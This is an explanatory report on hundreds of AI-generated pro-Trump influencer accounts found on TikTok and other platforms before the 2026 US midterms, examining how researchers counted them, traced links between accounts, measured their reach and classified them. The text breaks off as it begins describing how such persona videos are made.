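# AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on social media before the 2026 US midterms

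## What are AI influencers, and what happened before the 2026 midterms?

In three AI-generated TikTok videos from the months before the November 2026 US midterm elections, three women each say, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." One is a blonde among a group of women at a racetrack, one is a brunette at a stadium, and one is a redhead at a basketball court. All three videos have the same caption, with the same missing space: "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!"

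The New York Times' *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media* (2026), which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in full, identified at least 304 TikTok accounts with videos of AI-generated pro-Trump influencers. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson, an analyst at Alethea, a company that deals with online threats, found nine on YouTube. In May, the news agency AFP described more examples in a report that The Star published as *Fervent and fake*. Most of the characters passed for ordinary, if very good-looking, Americans with opinions on immigration, abortion or the war in Iran. None of the accounts the Times reviewed told viewers that the person on screen was AI-generated, and neither the Times nor AFP could establish who was behind them.

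Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and before the 2026 vote Republicans controlled both. Democrats needed a net gain of three seats to take the House and four to take the Senate, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026), an Associated Press report from election night. A Democratic Senate could obstruct Trump's agenda for his last two years in office, including his hopes of keeping the Supreme Court on a conservative course. Trump was not on the ballot, and when he is not running, his party has struggled to turn out the infrequent voters who helped him win. Videos that build rapport with people who already like Trump could in principle have helped turn out those voters, but nothing in the Times or AFP reporting shows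 that the makers had turnout in mind.

### The terms

An *AI influencer* is a social media account that presents an AI-generated person as real. The generated face, body and voice are the *avatar*. More than one account can use the same avatar. The Times saw the same woman in a wheelchair, wearing a purple top, on multiple accounts, so counting accounts does not give the number of invented people.

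A *deepfake* is AI-made media that shows a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they never did or said. Political advertisers also used deepfakes in 2026. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), an AFP report, describes a lifelike video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11." Makers of deepfakes often start from genuine material. In the sample analyzed in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), most videos with both AI picture and AI sound used real footage as a template and added what appeared to be AI-generated speech. Such videos are commonly called lip-sync deepfakes.

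As far as anyone has reported, the women at the racetrack, the stadium and the basketball court are not copies of real women, so they are not deepfakes in this sense. They are hard to refute because no real person can come forward and deny the images, as the victim of a deepfake can. A sceptic instead has to find evidence that the person doesn't exist. For example, an Army spokeswoman said that officials could find no records of a soldier called Jessica Foster, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026). Some images belong in both categories, such as those in which an invented soldier, who is an avatar, walks beside a deepfake of Donald Trump.

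An *inauthentic account* misleads others about who runs it or why. It doesn't have to use AI. In 2024, according to the same Post article, inauthentic accounts made real European influencers look like devoted Trump supporters. An AI influencer is inauthentic by definition because the person it presents doesn't exist. How platforms treat an inauthentic account depends largely on what they think its purpose is.

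A *spam account* posts repetitive or deceptive material to gain views, followers or money. Meta's *Spam* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, describes spam as deceiving or overwhelming users to inflate viewership. Examples include posting at very high frequency and selling accounts or likes.

A *covert influence operation* is a coordinated effort that hides its operator in order to sway public debate. Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, set out what TikTok looks for before it applies the term. Brie Pegum was then the company's head of product for authenticity and transparency. TikTok wants evidence that:

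- the accounts coordinate with one another, for example because one entity operates them or because they use the same devices
- they mislead users or TikTok's systems, for example by hiding their location or using fake personas
- they are trying to manipulate public debate so as to affect what a community believes or decides.

People who exploit an election for profit fall outside the category unless they meet these criteria. TikTok still forbids what they do, under a rule against posing as a nonexistent person with a demonstrated intent to mislead.

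Outsiders can often see signs of coordination, such as the shared caption, and of deception, such as an invented woman who claims to be real. An operator's purpose is much harder to see, because someone who wants Republicans to win and someone who wants advertising money can post the same video. Pegum also wrote that most inauthentic behaviour visible from outside does not belong to covert influence networks, which hide their links more carefully and usually take a technical investigation to find. If that is right, clumsiness is evidence of spam, but only weak evidence, because political operators can be clumsy too.

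Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for particularly sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Earlier wording also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate," but the current wording does not. Under a literal reading, a sophisticated network run for money could therefore fall inside Meta's most serious category but outside TikTok's. Meta adds the label "foreign interference" when the operators are in a different country from their audience.

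### How an account with no followers finds viewers

On older social networks, a post mainly reached people who followed its author. TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, shows videos that a recommendation system picks for each user. According to TikTok (2023), the system ranks videos by how likely they are to interest the user, based on what the user has liked, shared, commented on and followed, and on details of the video such as its caption and sounds. Watching a longer video to the end is a strong sign of interest, while language and country settings have less weight. An account's follower count and the success of its earlier videos are not direct factors, although accounts with many followers still tend to get more views.

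A new account's early videos can therefore reach strangers. The system sometimes shows users a video unrelated to their known interests, partly to test what else they might like. If some of them finish the video, comment on it or follow the account, the system may recommend the video to other people with similar tastes, and their reactions can spread it further.

Some of the pro-Trump scripts suit this system well. In one TikTok video quoted by AFP, a woman in a red MAGA hat (for "Make America Great Again", Trump's slogan) asks Trump voters to "say it loud in the comments" and promises them a new follower from Texas. The system can use each comment as a signal of interest.

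Using many accounts probably also helps. TikTok says its feed generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, and does not recommend duplicates or spam. An operator who gives one script to many accounts, each with a different woman, may get past those checks because the results look like separate videos by different people. This is an inference from TikTok's published rules, not from records of how the 2026 videos spread.

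Users have some control over which topics TikTok recommends. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how the For You feed responds when an account tries to get rid of a topic. The most effective explicit signal was marking a video "Not Interested", but the researchers found that option buried in the interface. Once the accounts stopped sending such signals, the unwanted topic dominated many of their feeds again. Low-effort AI-generated videos made up more than half of the posts that TikTok recommended to new accounts, according to a finding by the video-editing company Kapwing cited by Tubefilter (2026).

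### Voices before faces

Mass-produced political videos appeared on TikTok before AI avatars did. In September 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, found 17 TikTok accounts using AI text-to-speech software to narrate conspiracy theories about celebrities. Palmer and Huet (2024), in *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation*, reported for NewsGuard that the practice had grown and moved into politics. They counted 41 accounts in English and French that had published 9,784 videos between March 2023 and June 2024 and drawn over 380 million views, or roughly 39,000 per video. They called the accounts *content farms*, which are businesses that produce large volumes of cheap posts for advertising income or paying clients.

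NewsGuard's analysts found the videos by searching for generic words and hashtags such as "breaking news" and #Trump, then checked the audio with an AI detection tool. This search misses accounts that use other words, so 41 accounts is better read as a minimum. Seventeen of the accounts regularly posted false pro-Kremlin stories about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen appeared to qualify for TikTok's Creator Fund, which paid creators based on views and engagement, so money may have been a motive.

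Much of this happened again in 2026. Palmer and Huet found the same scripts on several accounts, with a different AI voice on each, just as three different women later spoke the same sentence about Trump. NewsGuard could not determine who ran the accounts. TikTok's rules already required an *AI label*, a notice that AI made or altered a post, for realistic AI scenes or people, but none of the false or misleading videos NewsGuard identified had one. TikTok had removed 14 of the accounts before NewsGuard contacted it, and another eight went offline afterwards, leaving 19 active on 10 July 2024.

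*Social media accounts use AI-generated audio to push 2024 election misinformation* (Swann, 2024), written for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, described the usual format of these videos: a sensational headline, often on a red background, then clips or still photographs of famous people with an unseen narrator speaking over them. One such video, which falsely announced that Trump was pulling out of the presidential race, had more than 161,000 views before TikTok took it down. One reason to use only AI audio was that it tended to be cheaper than AI video.

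Some social media accounts already used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on online deception, cites a study of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures in which 0.052% were artificial. By 2025, AI-generated people were also speaking in videos. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) described a realistic-looking TikToker who spread a baseless rumour about a Florida detention centre in words taken entirely from a real creator. That August, a reporter found 88 TikTok accounts that used avatars of real journalists to spread false stories about kidnapped children, according to Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions*.

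An invented supporter deceives viewers about who is speaking, so fact-checking the words will not expose the deception. PolitiFact could test a narrator's announcement of Trump's withdrawal, but "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" makes no comparable factual claim. In the three videos that open the Times report, the only thing to check is whether the women are real. Some avatars did make allegations that reporters could check, including the platinum blonde whose unfounded corruption claims about California's governor Trump reposted.

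A viewer who sees hundreds of people each speaking for themselves may conclude that most people agree with them, whereas forty-one accounts with narrators just look like forty-one small news channels. The false impression that an opinion is widely held, created by many seemingly independent voices, is called the *illusion of consensus*. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public what AI can do, told the Times that the accounts were meant to create this illusion. He was judging by the number of videos, since the operators were unknown.

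A face also gives an account a character people can get to know. The Washington Post article on Jessica Foster notes that image generators have become better at keeping an invented person consistent across many photos and videos, and at placing that person next to real public figures. Such a character can have a job and a home state, and can be shown at that week's events. People talk to Foster in the comments, and one asked why she never replied.

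### Timeline

The exact start date is unknown. In April 2026, the oldest visible video on nearly all the accounts that the Times found was less than a year old, but operators can delete older videos.

- 27 November 2025: An Instagram account posts the first video of "Jessica Foster", an invented US soldier.
- January 2026: The New York Times begins tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok.
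- 20 March 2026: The Washington Post article on Foster, by then followed by more than a million accounts, runs in The Philadelphia Inquirer.
- 17 April 2026: The New York Times publishes its findings.
- 21 April 2026: WIRED reports that a medical student in India created the conservative nurse "Emily Hart", as ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) recounts.
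- May 2026: AFP describes pro-Trump avatars on TikTok and Instagram.
- July 2026: TikTok says it will test better detection of accounts devoted to AI-generated spam on politics and other sensitive topics, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both the House and the Senate, as St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, reported the next day.

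## What did the New York Times find on TikTok?

The count of at least 304 TikTok accounts comes from an investigation by Tiffany Hsu, who covers disinformation and foreign influence for the New York Times. The paper counted the accounts between January 2026 and the article's publication in April. Some of the accounts disappeared before publication.

### What the Times counted

The 304 TikTok accounts the Times counted all shared AI-generated pro-Trump videos, but they may not all be political accounts. The Times did not publish a minimum number of these videos for an account to be counted, so some accounts may have posted about Trump every day and others only once or twice. The Times described some accounts as only partly political. Several looked like romance scams, and others sold hair removal creams or tours to China and filled their feeds with AI-generated posts about entertainment, sport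 and religion. Many of the accounts seemed intended to change viewers' political opinions, but the Times did not say how many accounts were of each kind.

The Star's reprint of Hsu's article omits the romance scams and the hair removal creams. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's shorter version omits the account whose avatar kept changing and TikTok's reply, in which the company blamed spammers.

Most of the accounts claimed to come from a particular US state. Their avatars often appeared in military settings or dressed as immigration agents. The English was often stilted, with captions that called Trump the "presidont" and described the accounts as "sharing you the truth."

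None of the accounts that the Times reviewed disclosed using AI, though it is unclear whether reporters checked all 304. The day before the Times article, Tuquero (2026) reported in PolitiFact on at least 11 similar accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted videos of AI-generated American service members. Some of those videos were labeled as AI-generated.

Alethea's announcement of the nine YouTube accounts that Eric Nelson found mentioned only "several additional" accounts and gave no names, audience figures or search method. The nine accounts show that such avatars had also reached YouTube, but not how common the avatars were there. Alethea wrote that the accounts added to "the network" already found by the Times and by GRAIL. The Times claimed only that many accounts belonged to linked clusters, and neither Alethea nor the Times published evidence tying the YouTube accounts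 to the ones on TikTok.

### Signs that accounts were linked

According to Hsu, several clusters of accounts used identical language, images, profile pictures and sound effects. The same characters appeared on different accounts, including a blonde with braids on a farm in evening light and a Black woman wearing aviators and a red MAGA hat. Some accounts also followed each other.

The Times gave the size of only two groups of accounts. At least 13 accounts had the same bio, "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump let me know," followed by the same flags and hearts. Over one week in the spring, ten accounts posted similar videos of a line of women in military fatigues. The women spoke in the same unnatural cadence, telling viewers to keep scrolling if this offended them and then urging them to hit "follow."

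Ordinary TikTok users reuse and remix each other's videos all the time, so researchers who look for coordination have to separate this from copying arranged by one operator. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026) tried to do so with 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US election, posted by 362,000 users. The researchers compared users on seven kinds of behaviour, such as using the same hashtags in the same order, posting within minutes of each other, linking to the same websites, and uploading similar speech or images. For most of these, a rare match counted for more than a common one, so sharing a viral hashtag did not make two users look especially alike. The researchers then removed the less connected accounts and inspected the densely connected groups that remained.

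Some behaviour was uninformative. TikTok users can reply to a comment with a video or combine their own video with someone else's. Luceri and colleagues found that users who did these things in similar ways were often ordinary people taking part in politics.

A shared sound effect is weak evidence of a link between two pro-Trump accounts, because anyone can copy a popular sound, but a shared mistake is much stronger evidence. The 13 bios all lack spaces around the ampersand and contain "Of", which is probably a typing error for "If". Thirteen people are very unlikely to have made the same errors independently. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, describes how researchers used similar evidence to find at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts aimed at Canadians, tracing the same formats, titles, captions and typos. Those accounts used deepfakes of real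 influencers, unlike the invented supporters the Times found, but the problem of tracing them was much the same.

Identical scripts are harder to judge, and a repeated sentence is probably best treated as a reason to look for other signs. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the election study, reported that comparing transcripts of the speech in videos did not reveal suspicious groups. The 2026 version, which used more videos, no longer listed speech among the failed signals and reported that accounts in many of the groups shared identical voice tracks.

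Both teams that have published their criteria give the most weight to several signs occurring together. In one group of 68 accounts in the 2025 version, every username began with the same presidential candidate's name, the accounts used identical hashtag sequences and posted one after another less than five minutes apart, and their videos had the same watermark. Any one of these signs might have an innocent explanation, but the combination is hard to explain without a common organiser.

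Alethea took the same approach to a set of TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated women as Iranian fighter pilots from late February 2026. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* lists similar creation dates, identical captions, patterned account names, and accounts with no followers but millions of likes. The company, which sells software for detecting such networks, conceded that any one of these could be a coincidence. Nelson told the Times that the pro-Trump accounts were "the first time I have seen something like this." He was presumably referring to such avatars in American party politics, since his company had studied the Iranian pilots.

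The pro-Trump accounts show some of the signs in this test. The three "made a friend" videos used the same script and the same caption, which was missing a space, and the Times found shared avatars and profile pictures elsewhere. But it could not determine when the accounts began, and it published no analysis of their usernames or exact posting times. Ten similar videos in a week are also much less closely timed than videos posted five minutes apart.

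The evidence makes a common source very likely within at least some clusters, but it does not show that one operator ran all 304 accounts. The Times wrote that "many" were clearly linked, without giving the number of clusters or the share of accounts in them. The 13 accounts with the shared bio are about 4% of the total. Even accounts with a common source may have different operators, because unrelated people could have bought or copied the same scripts and avatars. Accounts that follow one another may have the same owner, or their owners may be trading follows to look more popular.

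Links between accounts also reveal little about motive. In the 2025 version of their study, Luceri and colleagues found a group of accounts with matching usernames, duplicated posts and the same person in every video. The accounts were selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise.

### The avatar that changed six times

The Star's version of the article includes the one account that the Times described over time. The Times began following it in early February, just after it started posting. At that point the avatar was a brunette with brown eyes, sitting in a car. By mid-April the account had posted 37 videos, about one every two days, and the avatar had changed six times. Among other changes, her hair had turned blond and her eyes blue.

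Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a co-director of GRAIL, suggested that some accounts might be making tiny changes to their avatars to target certain audiences. This could work even within one account, because TikTok recommends videos individually and could show a blonde version of the avatar to some viewers and a brunette version to others. But it would be an awkward way to target people, since anyone who followed the account could see a supposedly real woman's eye colour change, and the operator could open a second account for the second audience.

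Trial and error is a simpler explanation. An operator could post a few videos with one face, check the views and try another. The account whose avatar Trump reposted shows a hint of such adjustment. Her first two posts, on 15 January, gave her a heavy foreign accent, but she had an American one the next day. The six changes may also have been unplanned. If an operator generates each video from a new description instead of a fixed picture of the woman, she may look slightly different each time.

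View counts for each of the 37 videos would help decide between these explanations. If the operator was testing faces, successful ones should have stayed longer than unsuccessful ones. If the aim was to reach different groups, the topics or captions might have changed along with the face. If the changes were accidental, neither pattern should appear. The Times did not publish the view counts, so Schiff's suggestion remains possible but untested. One account is also too few to tell how often other operators changed their avatars.

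### How far the videos reached

Hsu reported that several accounts had more than 35,000 followers and some posts had more than 500,000 views. The account that Trump reposted had more than 51,000 followers. These figures are for the most successful accounts and videos, and the Times gave no totals, averages or medians.

Multiplying 304 accounts by 35,000 followers gives over 10 million, but this is not a valid estimate of their total following because most of the accounts may have had very few followers. Even the true total would not equal the number of people who followed them, since one person can follow several accounts and some of the accounts followed each other. View counts don't show how many people watched either, because the same person can watch many of the videos, and the Times warned that bots may have inflated engagement.

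Very few TikTok videos get 500,000 views. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) collected nearly all the available posts from one hour in April 2024. The most common view count was around 100, though a few very popular videos raised the mean to about 2,500. In the researchers' wider data, the mean for US posts was about 6,300, so a pro-Trump video with 500,000 views had about 80 times the US mean. The comparison is rough because the data are two years older, but it shows that such a video is a poor guide to how many views the hundreds of others got.

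Two investigations of other AI-generated accounts reported fuller figures. Tuquero counted 24.9 million views of the fake military videos on the 11 accounts. The average per video on each account ranged from 628 to 465,127, so a single average for all 11 would describe hardly any of them. Steel reported 22.1 million plays for 3,201 videos on the Canadian network, or about 6,900 each, but one invented story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump accounted for 5.1 million of those plays.

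| Investigation | Accounts found | Videos | Total views | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, pro-Trump avatars | At least 304 on TikTok | Not published | Not published; some posts above 500,000 | No total; several accounts above 35,000 |
| Tuquero, fake service members | At least 11 on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube | Not published | 24.9 million | More than 174,000 combined |
| Steel, deepfakes aimed at Canadians | At least 293 on TikTok and Instagram | 3,201 | 22.1 million | About 30,500 on TikTok in Canada and the US |

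The table also shows that the number of accounts is only loosely related to the size of the audience. Tuquero's 11 accounts had more views than the 293 in the Canadian network. The Times's figures put the pro-Trump videos at more than a million views in total, since at least two posts passed 500,000. The true total may be many times higher, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

### What the search could have missed

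The article does not give the Times's search terms, its procedure for finding further accounts, or a full list of the 304 accounts. This would be a serious gap in an academic study, because TikTok results depend heavily on the search method. For *WhichTok?* (2026), Jeon, Moy and colleagues ran the same searches, including "trump", through TikTok's official research interface and through Apify, a commercial tool that copies what TikTok's web pages show. The two sets of results had no videos in common. The Apify videos were far more popular, and those for "trump" spanned about five years, while the videos from the official interface spanned three months at most. Without access to everything on TikTok, the researchers could not tell which set was more representative.

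The Times did not publish how it found the 304 accounts, so we can only guess at how the sample might be biased. If it relied on TikTok's search page or recommendations, it probably found popular accounts more easily than obscure ones, and the 304 would have larger audiences than the accounts it missed. If reporters moved from one account to others with the same avatar or caption, they would have found linked accounts more easily than isolated ones, which would make the clusters look more dominant than they were. Neither bias would undermine the finding that the accounts existed, or that 13 of them had the same strange bio.

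The Times also had to decide which people were AI-generated. It mentioned warped American flags and other visible errors, but named no detection software. Reporters who rely on such errors will catch only careless operators, so bad English and odd speech may be more typical of the accounts the Times caught than of pro-Trump avatars in general. The Times could also have mistaken a real person for an avatar in single cases, but that is hard to believe for a woman who appears on several accounts with the same script.

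For these reasons 304 is a minimum. The count also misses accounts that disappeared before a reporter saw them. Steel and colleagues found that 12% of the posts in their data were gone after 26 days and 20% after 215 days, and concluded that users had removed most of the missing posts. But the Times counted accounts over several months, so fewer than 304 may have been active on any particular day.

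The search also started from pro-Trump material, so it can show that many pro-Trump AI accounts existed but not what share of AI influencers supported Trump. The Times said that neither it nor its experts had found similar left-leaning networks, but it gave no details of an equivalent search. The 304 accounts also don't show how much of TikTok's political content was fake, because the Times did not report how many political accounts or videos it had looked at.

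Outsiders have little material for checking any of this. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, a summary of the investigation, names one TikTok account, @perezfernandaus, as an example. Tuquero, by contrast, listed the accounts behind her PolitiFact article and archived most of them. TikTok told the Times that it had reviewed all 304 accounts and was removing them. Researchers without a list of the accounts can't repeat that review, and the removals will have made the original videos harder to find.

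## What did Purdue's researchers and AFP add?

Outsiders can't check the Times's list, so it matters whether anyone else found similar accounts. Researchers at GRAIL, the Purdue University lab, found about a dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Neither they nor the Times published these accounts' names or follower numbers, how the researchers found them, or how many were on each platform. The accounts on Instagram and Facebook can't be among the 304, which were all on TikTok. They show that such accounts were on Meta's platforms too, though a dozen is too few to show how common they were there.

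Political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff direct GRAIL. According to Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, the lab has about 15 projects besides AGORA, its archive of AI laws and policies. Those projects include research on AI in education, criminal justice and manufacturing. According to Purdue, the Schiffs' funders have included the US National Institute of Justice, the foundation Arnold Ventures and Google, which owns YouTube.

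GRAIL does not appear to have published a study of AI influencers as of early December 2026. Daniel Schiff's web page on his synthetic media research covers political deepfakes, detection and labelling, but doesn't mention invented influencers. The lab's contribution to this subject is therefore the dozen accounts and the co-directors' comments to reporters. Its published research on deepfakes is still useful, partly because it shows that existing categories fit invented supporters poorly.

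### The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database

Much of that research relies on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* as a public resource for researchers, journalists and policymakers. They modeled it on general databases of AI incidents, which collect cases of harm caused by AI. Political fakes are hard to fit into such databases because people see many messages over a long period, and it is hard to attribute a change of opinion to any one of them. The Purdue researchers therefore record political fakes whether or not anyone can show that they caused harm.

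An incident in the database is usually one image or video. It qualifies if it features or comments on prominent political figures or groups, or deals with an important social issue or event. The database also includes "cheapfakes", which people make without AI through simple editing such as cropping and splicing, and some genuine images that someone wrongly called deepfakes. The team initially left out audio-only recordings, and it excludes highly inflammatory sexual or violent material.

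The team began collecting deepfakes in June 2023. It starts with English-language news reports and social media posts about well-known deepfakes, then follows links to find more, a method called snowball sampling. This is a reasonable way to find fakes that got public attention, but it can't show how common fakes are, because it is likely to miss those that nobody reported.

Researchers then fill in a record for each item by hand. Some fields are factual, such as the number of views and whether the post had a label. Others require judgement, such as whether the purpose was to satirize or to damage someone's reputation, and who appears as the hero or villain. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that coding purposes and harms is partly subjective.

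In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the database to test deepfake detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that fact-checkers or news media had already verified as fake or genuine. They measured how well each detector ranked fakes above genuine items, on a scale where guessing scores about 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The best detectors from universities and government scored about 75% on images and 74% on videos. The most accurate commercial tool classified 77% of the videos correctly, but about 82% of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate.

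These results are more than a year old, and they can't show how well detectors would do on the pro-Trump avatars. Many items in the database depict famous politicians. Lin and colleagues suggest that some AI models did better because they could look up information online. That presumably helps most when journalists have already written about the person or event, and there is much less to find about an invented woman with a few hundred followers.

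### Why an invented supporter fits the database poorly

The video of the blonde at the racetrack who offers Trump supporters her friendship would probably qualify for entry, because it comments on a prominent politician. But a coder would have trouble filling in the target field, which records a name, a type of entity and any response. For a deepfake of a Senate candidate, the coder would enter the candidate's name and any response. Trump is the only real person involved in the racetrack video, but it doesn't show or attack him, and he could comment on it without settling whether the woman exists. The video deceives its viewers, but they are not a target in the same sense.

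Similarly, the field for the sharer records a name, occupation and follower count, but the name and occupation on the account may be fictional, like the woman. The coder would also have to leave the original source blank, since nobody has established who made the video.

The brunette at the stadium and the redhead at the basketball court would each need a separate record. A researcher could still notice the connection, because the database stores the text of each post and all three captions have the same missing space. But the fields that Walker and colleagues listed don't include one for links between accounts, or for an avatar that appears on several accounts. Much of the evidence about the 2026 accounts consists of such links.

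Other incident databases use a broader unit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Generated Persona 'Jessica Foster' Deceives MAGA Supporters Online* (2026) treats the invented soldier and her Instagram account as a single incident, which avoids having to choose one of her images. This works well for a famous character but would be harder to apply to hundreds of obscure accounts whose connections are uncertain.

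### Darkfakes, glowfakes, foefakes and fanfakes

GRAIL's researchers have also sorted political deepfakes into four types, based on whether they are realistic and whether they portray their subject positively or negatively. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) classified a sample from the 2024 US presidential election this way, with the following results.

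| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Darkfakes: 11.6% | Glowfakes: 10.1% |
| Unrealistic | Foefakes: 34.8% | Fanfakes: 43.5% |

A darkfake might show a politician taking part in an illegal deal, while a glowfake might show the politician giving a powerful speech that never happened. A foefake could turn an opponent into Darth Vader, and a fanfake could turn a favourite into a Marvel superhero. Several fanfakes in the 2024 sample used P'Nut, a squirrel that was famous on Instagram until animal control officers had it put down, to rally support for Trump. They could do this even if viewers knew the scenes were made up.

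Wack and colleagues' main finding was that 78.3% of the deepfakes in their sample were unrealistic, which suggests that most were not meant to fool anyone. They also found that people who used newer tools were no more likely to make darkfakes than people who used traditional editing.

The sample was small. Wack and colleagues report 70 items, but their percentages match 69, of which only eight were darkfakes. The items came from a database that started with well-known cases, so the shares may not match what voters saw. The finding is also about an election two years before the midterms, when realistic video was harder to make.

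The pro-Trump avatars look most like glowfakes, since the people seem real and the message favours Trump. But a glowfake shows a candidate or party in an invented flattering moment, whereas these videos show an invented supporter. The video of the woman at the racetrack portrays her positively, but she isn't a politician, and Trump, the other possible subject, never appears in it.

A single account can also fall between types. The platinum blonde whose video Trump reposted accused California's governor, Gavin Newsom, of corruption, so her message resembled a darkfake about Newsom. If she praised Trump in another video, it would be closer to a glowfake. Both videos would deceive viewers about her identity in the same way, but neither of the typology's two questions is about the speaker's identity.

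Some material around the avatars does fit the glowfake and foefake categories. A realistic picture of Trump walking with an invented soldier is close to a glowfake, because it shows him in a flattering scene that never happened. The anti-Trump Facebook page that AFP described, which shows the president riding a tricycle through rubbish, is a clear source of foefakes.

Wack and colleagues recommend detection and quick debunking for darkfakes, and teaching people about propaganda techniques for glowfakes. Because invented supporters fit these categories poorly, countering them probably requires some of both. Viewers need to know that a friendly stranger may not exist, but someone also has to find the accounts, and debunking one video would not stop other accounts from using the same script.

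### What AFP reported in May

AFP's report in The Star described individual posts in more detail than GRAIL had. Besides the woman in the MAGA hat who promised Trump voters a follower from Texas, it described a TikTok video of an AI-generated teenage girl on a beach with a US flag behind her. Text over the video read, "Trump is the future of America." On Instagram, an avatar calling herself a "MAGA patriot" said she "came out of the closet as a Trump supporter" while the Village People's "YMCA" played.

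These three posts encourage people to identify with a group, and none contains an argument for a policy. The Texas video also includes a direct request for comments. Such posts could serve a political campaign, but they would also suit someone who wanted a large conservative audience for another purpose.

AFP found evidence that at least one account was trying to make money. The Instagram bio of a pro-Trump AI influencer linked to a website selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. AFP did not report whether anyone bought the artwork or who owned the website. Whoever ran the account could also sincerely support Trump, since real campaigners sell merchandise too.

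Daniel Schiff thought the commercial motive was widespread. He told AFP that many of the influencers were "using politics as a means rather than an end", and he expected more AI-generated political messaging, mainly for profit, as the election approached. In April he had warned Tuquero, the PolitiFact reporter, that such accounts could expose people to cyberattacks.

His judgement deserves some weight because his lab had looked at such accounts. But he gave no figure for "many", and GRAIL has not published a breakdown of its dozen accounts by apparent motive. The artwork is the only example AFP described of a pro-Trump influencer selling something, so readers can't tell from its report whether most of the accounts were commercial or only those that were obviously selling something.

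Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emphasized the audience more than the money. In the Times article that The Star reprinted, she warned voters that they might see content "crafted to be particularly engaging or exciting to them." The co-directors' comments are compatible, because an operator who wants to sell artwork to Trump supporters also has a reason to learn which faces and slogans they like.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI told AFP that the accounts offered a glimpse of a future in which "hyper-targeted AI content" shapes public opinion. AFP reported no evidence that operators were already tailoring videos to individual viewers, and the Texas video addresses anyone who voted for Trump.

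### Do the counts support one another?

AFP reported "hundreds" of pro-Trump AI influencers, but it attributed their discovery to "US media" and gave no total of its own. It also mentioned two of the same topics as the Times article, abortion and the war in Iran. AFP's "hundreds" is probably based mainly on the Times's 304 accounts, though it could easily be mistaken for a second count.

"US media" may cover other outlets as well. In March, the Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran described AI-generated women posing as Trump-supporting soldiers, truckers and police officers on TikTok, Instagram and X. Either way, AFP was repeating others' findings, so its "hundreds" does not independently confirm the Times's number. AFP also mentioned GRAIL's accounts, but called them only "numerous".

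In July, *Pundit by Prompt*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, identified over 300 "assets" (accounts and other online outlets) that posted or promoted recurring AI personas or deepfakes of public figures (Sadek and Turner, 2026). Its subject was world affairs and its search covered more platforms, so the resemblance to 304 is probably a coincidence.

| Who counted | Number | Platforms | What they counted |
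|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | At least 304 | TikTok | Accounts sharing AI-generated pro-Trump videos |
| GRAIL | About 12 | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook | Further accounts of this kind |
| Alethea | 9 | YouTube | Further accounts of this kind |
| Tuquero | At least 11 | TikTok, Facebook, YouTube | Accounts mainly showing AI-generated service members |
| Sadek and Turner | Over 300 | YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites | Assets with AI personas or deepfakes discussing world affairs |

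The first three rows add up to about 325 accounts. The Times presented GRAIL's and Alethea's finds as additional to its own, so this is a fair minimum for what the three had found by April, though the Times found almost all of them. GRAIL's and Alethea's finds support the claim that such accounts existed on several platforms, but are too few to test whether there were hundreds on TikTok. The total excludes Tuquero's accounts because some of them may already be in the other counts.

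## How are these accounts made, and what do they cost?

Nobody has documented how the makers of the 304 accounts worked, because nobody has identified them. But companies openly sell the same kind of video, and researchers have analyzed videos from similar networks. The method has about six steps, few of which need much human work.

### From a persona to a post

The maker first chooses a persona, such as a friendly Texan woman in a MAGA hat, then uses an image generator to make a picture of her. Starting each clip from that same picture keeps her face roughly the same.

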